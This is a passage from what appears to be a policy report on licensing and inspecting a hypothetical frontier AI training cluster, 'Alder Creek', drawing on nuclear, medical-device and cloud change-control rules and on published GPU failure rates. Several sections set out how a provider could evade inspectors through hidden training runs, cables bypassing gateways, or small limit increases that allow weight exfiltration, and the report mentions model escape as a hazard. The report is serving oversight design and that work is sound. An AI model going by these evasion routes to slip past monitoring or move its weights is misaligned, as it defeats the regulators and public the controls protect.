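The main federal instrument in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

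Several bills would add legal powers. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Alder Creek's emergency-stop test would be a natural way to check compliance.

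Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts reports that an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. Alder Creek performs about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 72 hours. More importantly, the bill reverses the burden of proof used in acceptance, because the model stays in use until the government proves it is dangerous.

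Amodei's proposals of 30 November come much closer to a hold point, because companies would have to assess the risks before training. Diario TI adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. It also reports that regulators could block a training run, an internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he suggests no values and would have a qualified agency set them.

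These proposals are hard to reconcile with his own company's draft. According to Business Today, the draft would forbid other federal bodies from independently halting a model's development and would override state rules on audits and incident reports. In the essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. The company's position may have changed within a month, or the draft may describe what Anthropic thought Congress would pass.

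Critics think even the essay is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Casar, co-author of the bill to ban superintelligence, responded that society must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports the testing requirement but sees nothing in it yet that would give the tests any force. Acceptance criteria would be one way to do that, because they would state which test results keep the machines off.

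Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### Constitutional objections in the United States

A company that didn't want inspectors at Alder Creek could first challenge their legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. A regulator that based a permit system on an older law would probably lose such a challenge. Congress could address this by writing the hold point into a statute. For the same reason, Mark and Scher thought an approval scheme could survive only with new legislation.

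The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, limits surprise visits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, but that a judge may issue one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. A random draw from a published list is about as neutral as a plan can be. The problem arises less often at acceptance than in later audits, because an operator seeking permission has good reason to consent to inspection.

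Trade secrets are property under American law, so a company might claim that inspectors were taking them without compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms. It made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires as a condition of a permit. The exception should cover an inspector who examines Alder Creek's code and keeps it confidential, but it would not protect a regulator who published the code.

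The free speech objection is the hardest to predict. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges treated encryption source code as speech and ruled that the government could not require a licence to export it, although the court later withdrew the opinion. If training a model is also a form of expression, a permit requirement looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts are very suspicious of those. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and to carry the burden of proof. Under that rule, the regulator would have to prove that a facility should not operate, whereas acceptance requires the operator to prove that it should.

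The usual reply is that the government may regulate a dangerous activity even when it involves some speech, provided the rule has nothing to do with the message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for a park permit system that applied regardless of what people wanted to say. On this view, Alder Creek's criteria for locks, network traffic and emergency stops are fairly safe from challenge, because they would be the same for any model. The criterion that bans certain subjects from the pretraining data is much more open to challenge. A cautious legislator would put it in a separate section, so that a court could strike it down and leave the others in force.

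### What a delay costs

Alder Creek's accelerators cost about $3 billion and stay useful for perhaps four years, so each idle day wastes about $2 million of their value, not counting the building, the staff and any lost sales. Inspection costs much less. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more, roughly the value lost in half an idle day. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. A regulator that hires too few inspectors to save money is likely to cost the industry far more than it saves.

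Checking 2,950 accelerators instead of 298 takes 11 more working days, which costs about $22 million if the cluster sits idle throughout. Inspectors can avoid almost all of this cost by checking each hall while engineers are still commissioning the next one, but they would then have to make sure that nobody moved accelerators between halls after the check.

Suppose acceptance still adds 14 idle days, costing $29 million. Anthropic's draft bill treats $1 billion of damage as serious enough for the government to intervene. To be worth the delay, acceptance would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by about three percentage points. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a reduction of 0.03 points would be enough. Nobody can measure changes in probability that small, so the case for a hold point depends on how bad people think the worst outcomes could be. That case is weak for a training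 run similar to earlier ones and much stronger for one that goes well beyond them.

Companies worry more about their competitors than about depreciation. InfoCom reports that when OpenAI paused its training, it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Within one country, a rule that applied to everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. It would not restrain foreign rivals, and Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei wants to slow China too, by having Congress pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). That could give American companies time for inspections, but only while the controls worked.

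Delay also postpones any good the model would have done, for example in medicine. Two weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug, but an approval process without a deadline could last much longer. Automatic approval after a fixed period would protect the developer from a slow regulator, but it would also let an understaffed regulator approve runs that nobody had inspected. A better rule would give the official a fixed time to accept, refuse or name the missing evidence. If the official missed the deadline, the provider could go to a judge, but the machines would stay off in the meantime.

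## How quickly an accepted configuration changes

If an official accepts Alder Creek on a Monday, the provider will probably have removed some of the accepted servers from the cluster by Tuesday. The accepted configuration is a record of the hardware, firmware, software and network layout that the inspectors checked. Some parts of this record go out of date within the hour, while others may stay accurate for decades.

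### How often training stops

The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), which lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Later papers often quote 2.8 hours, which includes the planned interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and GPU memory caused another 72.

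Alder Creek has about six times as many accelerators. If interruptions rise in proportion, it would have

419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 47 a day,

or one about every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the same half-hour estimate for a cluster of this size. The calculation assumes that Alder Creek's equipment fails independently and as often as Meta's did, and that any failure stops the whole job.

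In a newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job using about 32,000 GPUs. That is an improvement on the Llama 3 rate, which works out at 3.8. At the newer rate, Alder Creek's 12,500 servers would have 29 interruptions a day. But the engineers also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, nearly three times what their measured rate implies. They attribute the 18 minutes to estimates in one passage and to production data in another, so 80 a day is less certain than the rate measured on the smaller job. Larger clusters may still fail more often per server, because they span several buildings and need more network equipment.

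New hardware also tends to fail more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 recently introduced accelerators. The longest time a large job ran there before failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Even after burn-in, Alder Creek's configuration might therefore change fastest in the months just after acceptance.

### From interruptions to replaced parts

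An interruption doesn't always change the configuration. Of the 678 interruptions Salpekar and colleagues list, 48 came from software bugs and 39 from faults in the operating system's core, which a restart usually cured. Corrupted calculations stopped the job 37 times, but the engineers traced them all to only seven servers. So at most 47 interruptions a day lead to a replaced part, and the true number is probably well below that.

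ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published figures closer to a replacement rate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two pretraining runs on 9,600 GPUs. The system removed at least one server from the job in 143 incidents during a three-month run and 80 during a one-month run. At the same rate per GPU, Alder Creek would have 17 to 28 such incidents a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If those rates are for servers, Alder Creek would lose 8 to 21 a day, which is roughly consistent with ByteDance's figures.

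When ByteDance's software can't quickly tell which server has caused a problem, it swaps a whole group of perhaps eight for standby servers, although usually only one or two are faulty. One interruption can therefore change eight servers in the job before a technician has replaced anything. The inspectors would have to include the standby servers in the accepted configuration too, or the first failure would bring in servers that nobody had checked.

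Servers under repair also complicate the search for undeclared runs. The 322 accelerators needed for a hidden run at the draft treaty's ceiling fill only 40 servers, and Alder Creek would remove that many for repair in roughly two days. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that repairs involving suppliers' network cards in Meta's ordinary servers took 198 hours on average. If Alder Creek's repairs took as long and each incident removed one server, between 140 and 230 servers, containing more than 1,000 accelerators, would be out of the cluster at any time. Most would be broken, but a dishonest provider could claim that servers used for a hidden run were also under repair.

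Counts of interruptions will also become a worse guide to how much hardware changes. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They therefore divided the job into large groups of GPUs that can restart separately while the others keep training, which raised the share to 80%. Parts still fail as often, so technicians could replace dozens a day while the log showed hardly any complete stops. The number of stops would then no longer be an upper bound on replacements.

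### Firmware and drivers

Training hardware is often so new that its makers are still correcting it. *TrainMover* (2024) lists bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates among the routine reasons for interrupting training. During the Llama 3 run, planned interruptions occurred a little less than once a day.

Meta (2024) reported in a June engineering post that its AI servers had 50 components that needed updates. Staff took small groups of servers out of service in turn until the whole fleet was done, so servers in the same cluster could run different low-level software during an update. Meta kept only the software inside each job consistent, including CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs.

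According to the post, the differences are brief. But in Meta's ordinary servers, Gupta and colleagues found that new network-card firmware took at least 60 days to reach 90% of the fleet, and the remainder could take more than 120. A new system that updated individual cards cut the time for 90% to under four weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for accelerator firmware. If an update at Alder Creek took 60 days, the cluster would run a mixture of old and new versions for two-thirds of the pretraining run, and the approved list would have to include both.

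Emergencies produce quicker changes. When a firmware bug in Meta's own network card silently corrupted data, engineers needed five weeks to produce a tested fix and about six more to install it everywhere. In the meantime, they protected the data by reconfiguring servers not to use the affected piece of memory. Bugs in suppliers' network cards typically took about five months to resolve, and one took a year. Alder Creek's provider could therefore know about a serious flaw in its approved firmware for the entire pretraining run without having a corrected version to install.

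Monitoring can miss an unfinished update. In another emergency, Meta's staff copied corrected firmware into a standby slot on the network cards, where it would stay until they activated it. The monitoring system reported only the active version, so the team couldn't see how far the update had spread. At Alder Creek, an attestation report that covered only active firmware could be accurate even if a different version was set to load at the next restart.

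### The network

Connections inside a large cluster often fail and recover. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links a minute sometimes dropped out and came back during training. Engineers also restarted four switches during one frontier run without having to coordinate with the teams training the model. The network cards sent data by other routes, and training continued.

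Yet OpenAI's engineers write the routing table in each switch once, during setup, and then leave it alone. Switches in a conventional network keep recalculating the best routes, but the engineers turned that feature off. Instead, the sending network card chooses the path and avoids any that stop working. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that fixed routes also make the network easier to observe. An inspector could copy the tables at acceptance and compare them months later with the tables then in use, but would also have to check the network cards, since they choose the paths.

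Permanent link failures seem to be much rarer than a common estimate suggests. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a calculation that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come within half an hour. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a rate from the Chinese company Alibaba of 0.057% of such links a month, which would mean about two failures a day among 100,000 links. The five-year lifetime implies nearly 30 times as many, but it was only an assumption, so Alibaba's operating experience is the better guide to how many cables and connectors Alder Creek would replace.

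### Training code and data

Developers improve their code while a run is under way. Over three months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, or 17.3% of all incidents. That total covers 778,135 jobs, so the two large pretraining runs are a better guide to Alder Creek. Engineers updated the code 20 times in the three-month run, or once every four or five days, and 31 times in the one-month run, or about once a day. These rates depend on how many changes the engineers want to make, so they should not be multiplied by cluster size.

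ByteDance applies urgent fixes immediately. It saves less urgent changes until a failure stops the job anyway, with a default limit of 24 hours. This avoids an extra interruption, but the job may restart after a hardware failure with different servers and different code. An inspector who saw only the restart would not know whether the servers, the code, or both had changed.

The updates can also invalidate measurements from the acceptance tests. In ByteDance's two runs, updates raised training efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level. If Alder Creek's developer achieved the smaller improvement early in its run, the code would use 50% of the accelerators' peak speed instead of 40%. The run would reach its compute ceiling of 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 74 days instead of 93. Until the inspectors measured the speed again, the developer could hide undeclared work in the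 time saved.

Training data also change during a run. While training Llama 3, Meta increased the share of non-English text, used more mathematical material, added recent web pages and used less of the data it had found to be poor. It also lengthened the training passages in six stages. A developer could include the planned stages in its declaration to the inspectors, but not which data it would later decide to drop. There seems to be no published figure for how often developers change the tasks and graders during reinforcement learning.

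### New halls, new accelerators and new runs

A cluster can grow while it is working. Salpekar and colleagues describe a network designed to let Meta add whole buildings over time, until hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work together. They don't say how often buildings are added, and no other operator seems to have published that figure. Wan and colleagues mention a smaller expansion, in which a job gets more machines as it moves to longer texts. Adding a hall also disrupts the physical security of the existing ones, because builders need gates, passes and temporary power inside the fence.

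Accelerator generations change more slowly. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and its Blackwell generation in 2024, so a building that lasts 20 years could house ten generations if that pace continued. Operators do not always rebuild the site to suit new chips. In another June post, Meta (2024) explained that it had fitted 700-watt GPUs into an air-cooled data centre because it had no time to change the cooling. Engineers had to change the mechanical and thermal design of the servers and validate them again.

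A new generation of accelerators changes what a site can do even if its power supply stays the same. If Alder Creek replaced its accelerators with ones that did twice as much computation per watt, it could complete training runs twice as large in the same time on the same electricity connection. Failure rates may change too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, so a provider can't rely on old repair records to predict how often a new cluster will fail.

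New runs start far more often than new generations of hardware arrive. Alder Creek could fit about four 90-day pretraining runs into a year, but Meta's clusters in 2024 ran thousands of training jobs a day, some on a single GPU for a few minutes. There appears to be no count of how often a cluster starts a new kind of run, such as reinforcement learning with tools after months of pretraining. Regulators would find that number the most useful, because a new kind of run can introduce new hazards even if the hardware stays the same.

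### What stays the same, and for how long

A reactor's owner must give at least 270 days' notice before loading fuel. In that time, Alder Creek could have nearly 13,000 interruptions at the scaled Llama 3 rate and 60 to 280 code updates at ByteDance's rates. A reactor's neighbours have 60 days to request a hearing, which is as long as one of Meta's ordinary firmware updates takes.

The table ranks Alder Creek's properties by how long an inspector's record of them would probably stay accurate.

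| Likely period | Property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years or decades | Site, outer fence, building and maximum power supply | The long life of industrial buildings and grid connections; no published rate of change |
| Two to four years | Model of accelerator | Nvidia's release dates and the chips' useful life |
| Months | Number of halls and accelerators in the cluster | Staged expansion in Salpekar and colleagues; no published interval |
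| Weeks | Firmware versions across the cluster | Gupta and colleagues, for ordinary servers |
| Days | Training code | Wan and colleagues |
| Hours or minutes | Servers in the job, working links and the model's weights | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Wan and colleagues, and OpenAI |

Even the properties at the top can change sooner if the owner expands the site. A power connection also limits only the maximum power the site can draw. During the Llama 3 run, the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted to the midday heat, so two accurate measurements of the same machines could differ slightly.

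The table omits the limit on outgoing traffic and the list of permitted addresses because nobody seems to have published how often operators change them. Neither wears out, so the provider could keep both fixed for a whole training run, much as OpenAI does with its routing tables.

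## Deciding which changes require a new acceptance

Change control rules set out which changes to the accepted configuration the provider may make freely, which it must report and which need approval. If every change voided the acceptance, Alder Creek would lose its permission to operate within an hour. But some changes must void it, or the provider could pass the inspection and then rebuild the cluster. Re-acceptance means repeating some or all of the acceptance because a change has undermined its basis.

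Regulators of reactors, medical software and cloud services have already written rules of this kind. These rules differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the company making the change.

### The screening questions for reactors

The NRC explains that changes to a plant must follow separate rules after the reactor's ITAAC lapse. The main one is section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It allows the company to change its plant without a licence amendment if the licence's operating limits stay the same and the answer to all eight questions below is no. The right-hand column adapts the questions to Alder Creek.

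| Would the change to the reactor... | Equivalent question at Alder Creek |
|---|---|
| make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent? | Does theft, an undeclared run or a model's escape become more likely? |
| make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Is a gateway, monitor or stop control more likely to fail? |
| make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse? | Would a theft or an escape do more harm? |
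| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Would the failure of one safeguard matter more, perhaps because its backup has gone? |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Could harm come about in a way that nobody considered at acceptance? |
| make a malfunction with a new result possible? | Could a gateway that used to block all traffic when it failed now let everything through? |
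| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Does the change alter a pass value, such as 5.4 gigabytes of outgoing data a day? |
| depart from the approved method of analysis? | Would the provider's software replace the inspectors' own traffic meter? |

Under the rule, something is a change only if it affects what the equipment is designed to do, how staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it works. Replacing a worn pump with an identical one therefore doesn't normally require answering the eight questions.

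The company answers these questions itself. It must write down its reasons, keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Alder Creek could complete eight pretraining runs in 24 months, so its regulator would need reports much sooner.

The "more than minimal" test dates from 1999. An NRC staff paper (1999) proposed replacing the older "unreviewed safety question" test with one that allowed minimal increases in risk, and the final rule (Federal Register, 1999) adopted that principle. The test works fairly well for reactors because engineers can estimate how often a pipe will burst. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

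Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model gets past a network barrier, so Alder Creek's provider could describe almost any increase as minimal. The questions about new kinds of failure, pass values and measurement methods would be more useful there, because answering them doesn't require a probability.

The questions also apply only when somebody changes something. A model stolen late in a training run does more harm than one stolen early, even if the provider and developer have changed nothing. Hold points during the run have to address this increase in potential harm.

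### Design tiers and the Vogtle amendments

The NRC also sorts design information in advance by how hard it should be to change. In a certified reactor design, Tier 1 contains the top-level descriptions and the ITAAC, which the NRC has approved and certified. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, which the NRC has approved but not certified (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A company must comply with both tiers, but it can depart from much of Tier 2 after answering questions like those in section 50.59. Departing from Tier 1 has traditionally required the NRC's permission.

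At Alder Creek, the limit on outgoing data would belong in Tier 1 and the make of gateway that enforces it in Tier 2. The provider could screen and install a different gateway, but it couldn't raise the limit.

The NRC needed more than two tiers, so it marked some Tier 2 information with an asterisk to show that changes to it needed prior approval. An NRC self-assessment found that this category could be clearer. In 2017 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to let it treat departures from the asterisked information at Vogtle like other Tier 2 departures unless they met certain criteria.

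At Vogtle, the hard-to-change tier contained too much, so many changes needed the NRC's approval. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* counts 195 requests for licence amendments for the two new units, plus 9 exemptions and 18 permissions to use alternatives to engineering codes. Roberts, the manager responsible for the units' ITAAC, reports in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* that the NRC took a median of 184 days to review an amendment. The fastest review took 52 days, for a request to clarify the wording of an ITAAC item about parts inside the reactor vessel. Changes to the licences also cut the number of ITAAC for Unit 3 from 875 to 398. Roberts advises future writers to concentrate on equipment that matters for safety and leave out unnecessary detail.

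If Alder Creek's developer requested a change on the first day of pretraining, a 184-day review would end about three months after the run did.

An interim NRC process let work at Vogtle continue during these reviews. Southern Nuclear used a preliminary amendment request to ask whether the NRC objected to it building a changed part before the agency decided on the amendment. The NRC wouldn't answer until the company had also submitted the amendment request itself, and "no objection" did not mean approval. If the NRC later refused the amendment, the company had to build the part as the licence described it. In 2016, Southern Nuclear asked for an even faster process for work that had already departed from the licence in ways that mattered little for safety (Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment*). A notice in the Federal Register (2018) indicates that this second process never took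 effect.

People disagree about how much harm the approvals did. *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says they forced builders to reorder work and move staff. Nist and Lopez-Santiago's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), written for the NRC, says the agency caused no unnecessary delay and almost always decided by the date the company had requested. Both could be accurate, because a builder that knows approval will take six months will rearrange its work before choosing the date to request.

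The NRC's draft *Guidance for Changes During Construction for New Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2026) goes further than the interim process. It would let a company start building a changed part and submit its request up to 45 days later, but the company couldn't report the affected ITAAC item as complete until the NRC had approved the change. The guidance also describes a looser rule for Tier 1 as already in force, but Nuclear News reported the same month that the NRC was still only proposing to give companies more flexibility over design changes.

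The NRC can allow this flexibility because an unfinished reactor contains no fuel. At operating plants, a changed part can normally be installed and tested before the amendment is granted, but not used. Alder Creek could apply the same rule to equipment that stays disconnected from the cluster. Technicians could install and test a new hall while the regulator considered the change, and the provider would bear the cost if the regulator refused.

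### Approving future changes in advance

A maker of medical software that learns from data faces a problem closer to the AI developer's. Suppose the manufacturer of a program that finds bleeding in brain scans wants to retrain it every few months on new scans. Each new version could need a fresh review. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to approve such changes along with the original product. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the plan need no new application.

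The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- A modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and install them, with pass values fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

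At Alder Creek, the provider could write a plan for new drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls the accelerators. The description would cover later versions of the named drivers from the same manufacturer. Under the protocol, technicians would install each new version on 125 servers, repeat the speed and memory-clearing tests, and restore the old version if either test failed. In the impact assessment, the provider would explain that a faulty driver might leave one user's data in memory or misreport how much work a chip had done.

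The regulator reviews the method once instead of reviewing every update. But a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee and test. The FDA could approve a plan to retrain a program that finds bleeding, because it's clear what counts as a correct answer. A plan for giving a model new tools would be much harder to write, since the main worry is that the model will use them in unexpected ways.

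### Notice according to the type of change

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. In 2025 it published rules that sort significant changes to those services into four types.

| Type | What it covers | What the cloud company does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, including ordinary security fixes | Follows its normal procedures, with no special notice |
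| Adaptive | An occasional improvement that brings no serious new risk | Reports the change within 10 business days of finishing it |
| Transformative | A change with enough new risk to affect earlier decisions about the service | Announces its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 ahead, then reports the result |
| Impact categorisation | A change to how much harm a breach of the service could do | Obtains approval through a fuller review before starting |

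In an emergency, the company may make a change first if it has to, then supply the notices and complete any assessment afterwards.

This system suits a service that changes every day, and most of it would transfer easily. An agency that dislikes an announced change can stop using the service, but the people Alder Creek's model might harm are not its customers, so advance notice protects them only if the regulator can refuse the change. The company also chooses each change's type, and it will usually prefer one with less paperwork.

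### Accepting a process before the design exists

In the early 1990s, reactor designers wanted certificates that would last for many years, but digital control equipment chosen then would be obsolete before anybody built the plant. The NRC let them leave the detailed design of the controls until later and instead approved design acceptance criteria, which specified the procedures, limits and other attributes that the later design had to satisfy. The company then designed the controls in stages and showed through ITAAC that each stage met the criteria. The NRC also accepted this approach for control rooms, and for piping and radiation shielding, where the calculations depended on equipment that nobody had yet bought.

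Critics objected that this reopened the gap the 1989 rules were meant to close. The public could contest the process before construction, but not the control system itself, because it didn't exist yet. A company can also follow a careful process and still produce a bad design. The regulator then has to find the mistake late in construction, when correcting it costs the most.

Criteria that left much to interpretation also caused problems at Vogtle. Nist and Lopez-Santiago found that the company and the NRC sometimes understood the scope or pass value of an item differently, and that some of these problems emerged only when inspectors arrived. Roberts adds that anyone who writes an ITAAC item for a continuing programme should consider when the item will end.

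At Alder Creek, the regulator will have to accept some processes for updating code, rather than only finished code, because the developer will write much of its training code after the run has started. The regulator could approve a process in which two engineers review each update and an automatic test confirms that it doesn't touch the safeguards. That is reasonable as long as something outside the process limits the damage from a bad update. An error in ordinary pretraining code might waste a week of computing, but the gateway would still limit what leaves the cluster. If the code controlled the gateway, the regulator would have to check the updated code as well as the process.

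### One procedure for Alder Creek

These methods can be combined because they suit different kinds of change. The procedure below is illustrative, and its time limits are suggestions. For each change, the provider or developer works down the list and stops at the first description that fits.

1. The change restores what the inspectors accepted, with the same type of part in the same place running approved software. Record it in a log that the regulator can read.
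2. The change belongs to a kind that the regulator approved in advance, and it has passed the tests in the plan. Make it and report it within a week.
3. The change cannot make a safety claim false, alter a pass value or measurement method, or open a new route to harm. Write down why, make the change and report it within a week.
4. The change affects particular criteria but stays within the hazards and limits that the official accepted. Inspectors repeat the relevant tests before the changed part goes into use.
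5. The change brings a new hazard, exceeds an accepted limit or puts different people in charge. The official must make a new decision about the affected layer: the facility, the cluster or the run.

If waiting would leave a known danger unaddressed, the provider may make the change at once. It must tell the regulator the same day and complete any missing tests within a week. If the provider and the regulator disagree about which description fits a change, the regulator's view applies.

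A list linking each criterion to the equipment and software it relies on would make the procedure much quicker. An engineer replacing a switch, for example, could see at once that the network and management tests depend on it. The NRC asks reactor applicants for a similar cross-reference table.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a failed accelerator with one of the same model. | Record it. | The cluster is as the inspectors accepted it, provided that the new chip proves its identity and the log shows where the old one went. |
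| The manufacturer issues an urgent security patch for server firmware. | Install it now, report it the same day and finish the tests within a week. | Attackers may already know about the flaw. |
| The provider installs a new driver. | Follow the plan approved in advance. | Drivers change often, and standard tests can show whether this one affects speed or memory clearing. |
| The provider adds 20,000 accelerators. | Obtain a new decision on the cluster before connecting them. | The accepted limit was 100,000. |
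| The provider adds an outside network link. | Repeat the boundary tests before connecting it. | The link is a new way out for the weights. |
| The developer changes the pretraining code. | Follow the approved process if the change leaves the safeguards and limits alone. Otherwise repeat the affected tests first. | Most updates affect only how well the model learns. |
| The developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning with tools. | Obtain a new decision on the run. | The model can now act on other systems. |
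| Another company takes over the building and cluster. | Obtain a new decision on the facility and cluster, but reuse the physical evidence. | The machines are the same, but the staff and their loyalties may not be. |

Even a like-for-like replacement changes the inventory, which must exactly match the declared list, so the regulator must agree beforehand how the provider will update that list. The log should track each failed accelerator until it is returned to the manufacturer or destroyed, so that the provider can't collect supposedly broken chips for a hidden run.

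A new driver that speeds up training also leaves spare time for undeclared work. The plan therefore has to include a new speed measurement, and the provider must use the result when it accounts for accelerator time.

The 20,000 new accelerators alone could complete a run at the draft treaty's ceiling in about a day and a half. Technicians should test them on random text, with no connection to the training data or anything outside the facility. If the provider had hidden 322 wrong chips among them, inspectors would need about 185 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take five teams less than a day. Inspectors wouldn't need to recheck the old halls in the same way, but the emergency stop would have to work on all 120,000 accelerators together. The run's own compute ceiling of 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP wouldn't rise automatically, so with the extra machines the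 developer would reach it after about 77 days and then have to stop or ask for more.

A new outside link running at one gigabit per second could carry out a compressed copy of the weights in a little over an hour, though an engineer might see the link as trivial, especially if it is only for maintenance. Its traffic would have to count toward the cluster's existing limit on outgoing data.

Some changes to the code are harder to classify. An update that improves how the model learns from each batch of text can follow the approved process, even though it may make the final model more capable. Scheduled tests of the model have to detect any such gain in capability. An update that moves the compute counter into the developer's own program needs approval first because it changes how inspectors measure the run. The process should automatically hold any update that touches the counter, the monitoring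 or the stop control.

The move to reinforcement learning may involve no new hardware, so a rule triggered only by equipment changes could miss the most important change on the list.

The NRC's eight questions would also miss a takeover in which the new owner kept the plant and its procedures unchanged. After a takeover at Alder Creek, the regulator could keep the cable maps and speed measurements if it checked that they were still accurate. It would have to repeat the tests of the guards and the emergency stop with the new staff. The old company's administrators would have to lose their accounts and keys before the new company took control.

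### Continuous attestation

If every device can sign a report about its firmware, a regulator could collect those reports continuously and visit much less often. A switch could disconnect any accelerator that failed to report or reported an unapproved version. These reports would then enforce the firmware criterion throughout the training run, which periodic inspection can't do, because an administrator could reinstall the old firmware after the inspectors left.

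If each accelerator reported every ten minutes, the regulator's computer would receive 14.4 million reports a day. If one in 100,000 failed for an innocent reason, such as a lost message, there would be 144 false alarms a day. Disconnecting an accelerator only after two failures in a row would prevent most of these, unless one fault, such as a broken switch, affected many reports at once. Waiting for a second failure would also give a cheat up to 20 minutes before disconnection.

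Attestation is less useful for the other facility criteria. It still can't detect an accelerator that was never on the list. It may confirm a gateway's settings without revealing a cable that bypasses it. It provides no evidence about whether guards search people's pockets or whether an operator will press the stop button.

Accelerators with valid firmware could also run undeclared jobs. Fingerprinting the training code as well would help, but each update would change the fingerprint, and the regulator would still have to find out whether the update mattered.

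Repeated inspection also has serious gaps. If the provider connected a secret cable on ten days in a year and inspectors made four surprise visits on random days, they would have about a 10% chance of visiting on one of those ten days. A 95% chance would require more than 100 visits a year. Even a visit on the right day could miss the cable, because the thief needs it for only an hour or so. Cameras, seals on cable ducts and a traffic meter owned by the inspectors would protect better than either visits or attestation.

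Attestation could therefore replace routine rechecks of firmware and part of the inventory check, if engineers can make it work securely across a large cluster. Inspectors would still have to visit the site to search rooms, test people and confirm that the reports came from chips in the building.

### Small changes that add up

The limit on outgoing data at Alder Creek allows 486 gigabytes to leave in 90 days, and a compressed copy of the weights takes up 500. Suppose the provider asks to raise the limit by 2% to send extra maintenance records. The new limit is 496 gigabytes, still too little for a full copy. A few weeks later the provider asks for another 2%, which raises the limit to 506. Each request looks small, but together they make the safety claim false because a full copy of the weights could now leave within 90 days.

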